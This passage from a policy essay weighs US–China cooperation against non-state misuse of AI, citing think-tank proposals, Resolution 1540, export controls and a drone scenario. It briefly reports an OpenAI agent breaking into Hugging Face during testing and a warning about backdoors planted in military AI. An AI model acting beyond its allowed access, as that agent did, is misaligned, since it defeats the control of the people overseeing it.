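Kahl made the clearest claim that the unofficial talks had affected policy, though it concerned nuclear weapons. He told the webinar that the teams had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that he and his colleagues were proud to see Biden and Xi endorse the principle in Lima. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the talks, went further and said the Lima understanding came from the glossary. Both men had an interest in the project's success, and neither described how its work had reached the presidents.

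The American half of that understanding also predates the talks. Zhu recorded that Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly promised on 25 September 2019 that humans would keep control of nuclear launches, four weeks before the first session in Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander believe that each government chose this restraint for its own reasons and the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. The talks may still have helped by showing American officials that a Chinese team would accept the principle.

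The case for influence is weaker on non-state groups. The sentence about terrorists in China's 2023 Initiative resembles what Fu and Allen wrote in 2020, but the worry was already common, and Zhu credited it to policy research dated 2018. Fu praised the Initiative in her later essays without claiming any part in it. Her silence doesn't rule out a private role, since officials can use an unofficial proposal without crediting it, but nothing published shows one.

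Mythos is enough to explain the US Treasury's interest, without any influence from Fu. Bessent's department was already working with the 11 largest US banks to patch their software, so it had its own urgent reason to keep such models away from criminals. The timing at Brookings also suggests that the unofficial talks were not the source. Treasury officials had already announced the topic when Hass and Chan argued there for working with China against misuse by non-state groups.

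## Whether the two powers could keep AI weapons from non-state groups

In early 2026, four members of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks published short essays on whether the United States and China could act together against non-state groups that misuse AI. Kyle Chan argued for cooperation in *AI risks from non-state actors*, and the other three replied to him.

Developers in the two countries build most of the world's leading models and run its most powerful computing clusters, so Chan thought the countries were unusually able to limit the danger. He also thought they had the same reason to, since an attack on a power grid or a bank could hurt either of them. He wanted common safety guidelines, including limits on the help that models give with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. If only one country's developers adopt such limits, a terrorist can use the other country's models,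 a problem Chan called "safety arbitrage". He also wanted the two countries to share information about people who had tried to misuse models, and to set up hotlines. He gave the example of an attacker who makes an attack on one country seem to come from the other. Officials who can call each other may discover this before anyone retaliates.

Chan listed small drones that find and strike targets by themselves among the dangers, but the guidelines he described don't deal with them.

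Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at Fu's centre, was more explicit than Fu. Zheng warned that terrorists might use AI-enabled weapons and wanted both governments to restrict non-state groups' access to the most dangerous AI capabilities and "enabling inputs". Zheng thought this should be easier to agree on than most military questions, because neither country would have to limit its own AI. But an agreement between two countries wouldn't be enough, because anyone intent on misuse could turn to a third country with looser rules. Zheng therefore wanted the two governments to agree on a few red lines and then take them to the United Nations.

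Qi Haotian of Peking University favoured smaller steps. An AI tool for designing organisms is most dangerous where laboratories are badly supervised and materials are easy to get across borders, so Qi would fix those weak points rather than restrict the general spread of AI. Countries could start by adopting basic safeguards in parallel while regulators exchanged information. Broad restrictions, Qi argued, would hold back poorer countries that need the technology.

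Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings liked Chan's measures but doubted they would be enough. Computers and biology laboratories are much harder to spot than nuclear plants, and governments have never agreed on a way to verify the ban on biological weapons. He thought controls would work only if the major powers acted with "shared purpose" and stopped using advanced technology against one another. He also urged China and Taiwan to find a formula for living together.

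That requirement is too strict. Washington and Moscow negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s while backing opposite sides in Vietnam. But recent restrictions on the drone trade support O'Hanlon. In August 2026, China tightened controls on drone-related dual-use goods bound for the United States, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a summary of the Chinese measures by the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC. China was retaliating for American restrictions aimed at it, which included a ban on new foreign drones.

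### Whether denial is easier to agree on than restraint

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, disagreed with Zheng. In the center's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), they called military AI the easiest subject for the two presidents to address, because both countries want to avoid an accidental war. They expected distrust over COVID-19 and over Beijing's use of AI against dissidents to hinder talks on misuse. They also cited China's poor compliance with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement.

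Xiao Qian of CISS held a view closer to Zheng's. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called misuse by non-state actors "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation". She suggested voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber activities that both sides would treat as unacceptable. She thought the main obstacles were political and asked both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. She also conceded that Beijing had not told the public what it wanted from the dialogue.

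The record so far supports Stokes and Remler. Chinese and American presidents have agreed on human control of nuclear launches and on human involvement in major military action, but they have announced no joint measure against non-state groups. That may only show that declarations are easy to make, since a president can promise to keep humans in command without changing anything his army does. Keeping AI weapons from non-state groups takes daily work by customs officers, police and companies, and some of that work means giving information to a rival.

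In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, suggested a way for the two countries to proceed without trust. Each would improve its own safeguards for its own reasons, while officials compared emerging threats and ways of testing for dangerous capabilities. Sheehan would share a safety technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. His proposal is probably the most that the two governments can manage now, but it leaves Chan's problem of safety arbitrage unsolved, because two countries that choose their safeguards separately will probably choose different ones.

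Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, doubted that China's army wanted to discuss military AI. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, he wrote that the Pentagon had twice asked the Chinese military to discuss the technology's risks, and that the Chinese side had refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. Meanwhile, China was earning credit abroad for its public calls for dialogue, and he named Fu among those who had made them. He argued that the foreign ministry couldn't stand in for the army in such talks because the ministry belongs to the government, while the army belongs to the Communist Party.

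Allen's testimony in another CSIS publication qualifies this a little. He represented the Pentagon at defence talks with the Chinese military in 2021 and gave a presentation there on how military AI could cause unintended escalation. So Chinese officers had at least heard the American case, even if they had not discussed it.

Events later in 2022 mostly supported him. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recorded in *Year in Review: Security and Foreign Affairs* (2022) that Beijing withdrew from all military-to-military contacts with the United States that year. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, wrote that Chinese officials often decline to use the existing channels during a crisis, and Chan's hotline would be of little use if they declined to use it too.

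Still, Allen's criticism matters less for keeping AI weapons from non-state groups than for limiting the two powers' own weapons. The Chinese officials who could stop a terrorist from buying a drone or misusing an AI model work mainly for the commerce ministry, the police and the internet regulator. The army, however, would be essential to preventing theft of its own weapons.

### Which groups, and which threats

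The two governments also have to agree on which groups to keep these weapons from. They agree about Islamic State and al-Qaeda but not, for example, about the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group. Washington removed the group from one of its terrorism lists in November 2020, a month before Fu's *Noema* essay. American officials said there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that it still existed. Beijing continues to treat it as a terrorist threat.

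"Non-state actor" is even harder to define. In the March 2026 CISS report by Lu, Xiao and colleagues, the legal scholar Li Qiang (not China's premier of the same name) defined the term as broadly as possible, to include companies, universities, non-governmental organisations and loose alliances of hackers, as well as terrorists and armed groups. Li's examples of harm included attempts to split the country. An American official who accepted that definition might end up helping Beijing against exile groups.

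This would make Chan's plan to share information on suspects hard to carry out. Sun Chenghao, writing in the same report, went further and wanted investigators to combine communications records, money transfers and travel data across borders. Sun acknowledged that the major powers are reluctant to share intelligence because they fear leaks, and wrote that counter-terrorism should not systematically violate privacy. But an American agency would also worry that Chinese police might use its data to find a dissident.

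Countries agree more about the threats themselves. In her chapter, Xiao wrote that they broadly regard AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation as near-term risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as unlikely but extremely serious. They still disagree about whether to assess risk by an actor's intentions or by the effects on society as a whole. She also worried about a shift in Britain and the United States from AI "safety" to AI "security", because governments find it harder to cooperate on anything they treat as a national security issue.

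Autonomous weapons rank lower on these lists. Xiao counted them among four main routes to misuse, but the nearest point of agreement she reported was that humans must keep meaningful control. Chan named biological weapons as the gravest concern. The experts are therefore most interested in cooperating on misuse of AI models, rather than on the AI-enabled weapons the original talks covered.

Evidence of actual use partly justifies this. Sun described terrorists' use of language models as scattered and experimental, and thought it had not fundamentally changed terrorism. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video of an AI-generated newsreader announcing the group's claim of responsibility. Some teenage attackers in Europe and the United States had used AI to write manifestos or prepare their attacks. None of these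 cases involved a weapon that chose its own target. Xiao cited growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks, but noted that the *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 dealt more with possible misuse by non-state groups than with documented cases.

Armed groups already use drones to kill. In August 2025, the Colombian government blamed dissident guerrillas for a drone attack on a police helicopter that killed at least 12 officers. Such groups already have drones and people who can fly them. AI could let them operate drones without a skilled pilot, or keep a drone on course when defenders jam its radio link.

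### The nuclear comparison and Resolution 1540

Zheng gave three reasons why the nuclear non-proliferation system, which was built mainly to restrain states, had also kept nuclear weapons from private groups. Governments tightly controlled the critical materials and technology. Export controls and treaties made each state responsible for the companies and people on its territory. The major powers also agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

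Nuclear controls on materials are the hardest to reproduce for AI. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare and which inspectors can weigh. AI's closest equivalent is advanced chips. Developers need thousands of them to train a leading model, but a small program that recognises vehicles runs on ordinary hardware. Controls on chips could therefore slow a group trying to build its own large model, but would do almost nothing to keep a group from using target recognition. Zheng accepted that limits on quantities and materials would not work for AI, and wanted governments to concentrate on the most catastrophic uses.

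State responsibility carries over better, and it has a precedent in Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in April 2004 with American and Chinese support. The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to maintain export and border controls over the related materials. It binds even countries that never signed the weapons treaties. It also avoids the quarrel over who is a terrorist by defining a non-state actor as anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities it covers.

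That definition would suit Washington and Beijing because neither would have to accept the other's list of enemies. But Resolution 1540 covers drones only if they are specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so a militia's drone carrying an ordinary explosive falls outside it. Extending the same approach to AI weapons would also be difficult because millions of people have good reasons to use software that recognises objects, whereas private individuals have no good reason to own a nerve agent. A new resolution would have to ban particular weapons or uses and leave the software legal. Russia, Britain or France could also veto it.

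Many governments would need help to enforce such rules. Lu Chuanying, in the CISS report, suggested borrowing from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, by setting minimum safety standards for open models and creating a fund to help countries comply. That goes well beyond what Qi or Sheehan thought realistic. Lu also warned that a non-state group might plant a hidden flaw in the AI of a state's nuclear command or strike systems and use it for blackmail. No export rule would address this danger, and each army would have to prevent it itself.

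### Whether each country would restrain its own companies

In April 2020, eight months before Fu's *Noema* essay, Elsa Kania, one of the sharper critics of Chinese arms sales, made the case for keeping AI weapons from non-state groups more plainly than Fu ever did. Kania expected the major armies to keep developing AI-enabled weapons, but she thought governments could still build on their "mutual interest" in limiting non-state groups' access. She suggested adapting existing export controls.

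Her evidence against China is mixed. She reported that Chinese companies had made more than 90 percent of armed drone sales, and that a state-owned manufacturer had opened factories for one model in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia, but those customers were states. Her example of a terrorist group with Chinese drones was Islamic State, which used drones from DJI, a company best known for consumer models, for surveillance and as improvised bombs. Stricter arms export rules would not have kept Islamic State from using them.

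Her broader concern is reasonable, because any army that buys such weapons can lose them, including armies supplied by the United States. Islamic State captured American-made equipment from the Iraqi army in 2014, and the Taliban took over much of what the United States had given the Afghan forces when those forces collapsed in 2021. Neither group got the equipment through a deliberate sale, so checks on the original buyer would not have prevented these losses.

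Software is harder to control, because companies in both countries profit from spreading it. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). One stated aim was to prevent misuse, such as AI systems writing and altering malicious software on their own. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It also lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

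The exemption for online services is less of a problem than it looks, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut users off. It can't do that once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, and the draft's outright bans would do little about such downloads. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the bans cover such things as models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents that serve national defence. These bans protect China's secrets, but a terrorist group would be more interested in a capable model that is free to download.

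The draft could help most with models that are not yet public. Open-source exports would need a simplified licence, and exporters must already register some transfers. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with Chinese state television said on 22 October that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Registration doesn't by itself test whether a model is dangerous, but it gives Beijing a chance to ask about the danger before release.

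Washington has been no more consistent. The Biden administration's export controls on model weights covered only closed models, as Just Security noted. In 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5, the first time it had done so for an AI model, and then reversed the decision. Lawfare reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model the day after the restriction and advertised that any business could download it. American technology companies signed a letter against a ban on open weights, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. The government settled on a voluntary scheme in which developers give officials access to leading models 30 days before release (CEPA).

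If either government restrains its own developers, the other country's developers may take their customers, which is a good argument for acting together. Sun wanted states to make their open-source companies responsible for models even after release. Xiao preferred to decide by capability, so that developers could openly release general reasoning and coding tools but would restrict models with proven chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities. She also had a recent example of the benefits of openness, in which an open Chinese model helped to contain an OpenAI agent that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.

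### A drone as an example

Suppose a company sells farmers and rescue teams a drone with a camera and software that picks out people, animals and vehicles. A militia wants to use the drone as a weapon.

Export controls could act first. A government can require a licence for drones with unusual range or carrying capacity, and block shipments to war zones. This works best against large orders of complete aircraft, and badly against cheap models and common parts, which a smuggler can buy in one country and drive into another. Even if China and the United States both blocked sales, the militia could look for a manufacturer elsewhere, as Zheng warned.

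The company can also check its customers. It can ask why a small trading firm needs 200 drones, record the serial numbers and report a suspicious order. Chan's information-sharing would help, because a buyer rejected by a Chinese seller may try an American one next. But the company can no longer track the drone once the first owner resells it or the militia steals it.

Safeguards on the software depend on where it runs. If the recognition system needs the company's servers, the company can suspend an account. If the software runs on the drone itself, the company may have no way to switch it off, and the militia could replace it with an open model anyway. The limits Chan proposed for chatbots wouldn't help. A chatbot can refuse a request for help with a weapon, but a recognition program only labels what is in the camera's images. A rescue team needs it to recognise people and vehicles as much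 as the militia does.

After an attack, investigators may still recover a serial number and trace the drone to its first buyer. If the manufacturer is Chinese and the victims are American, tracing it depends on whether someone in China answers the investigators' request.
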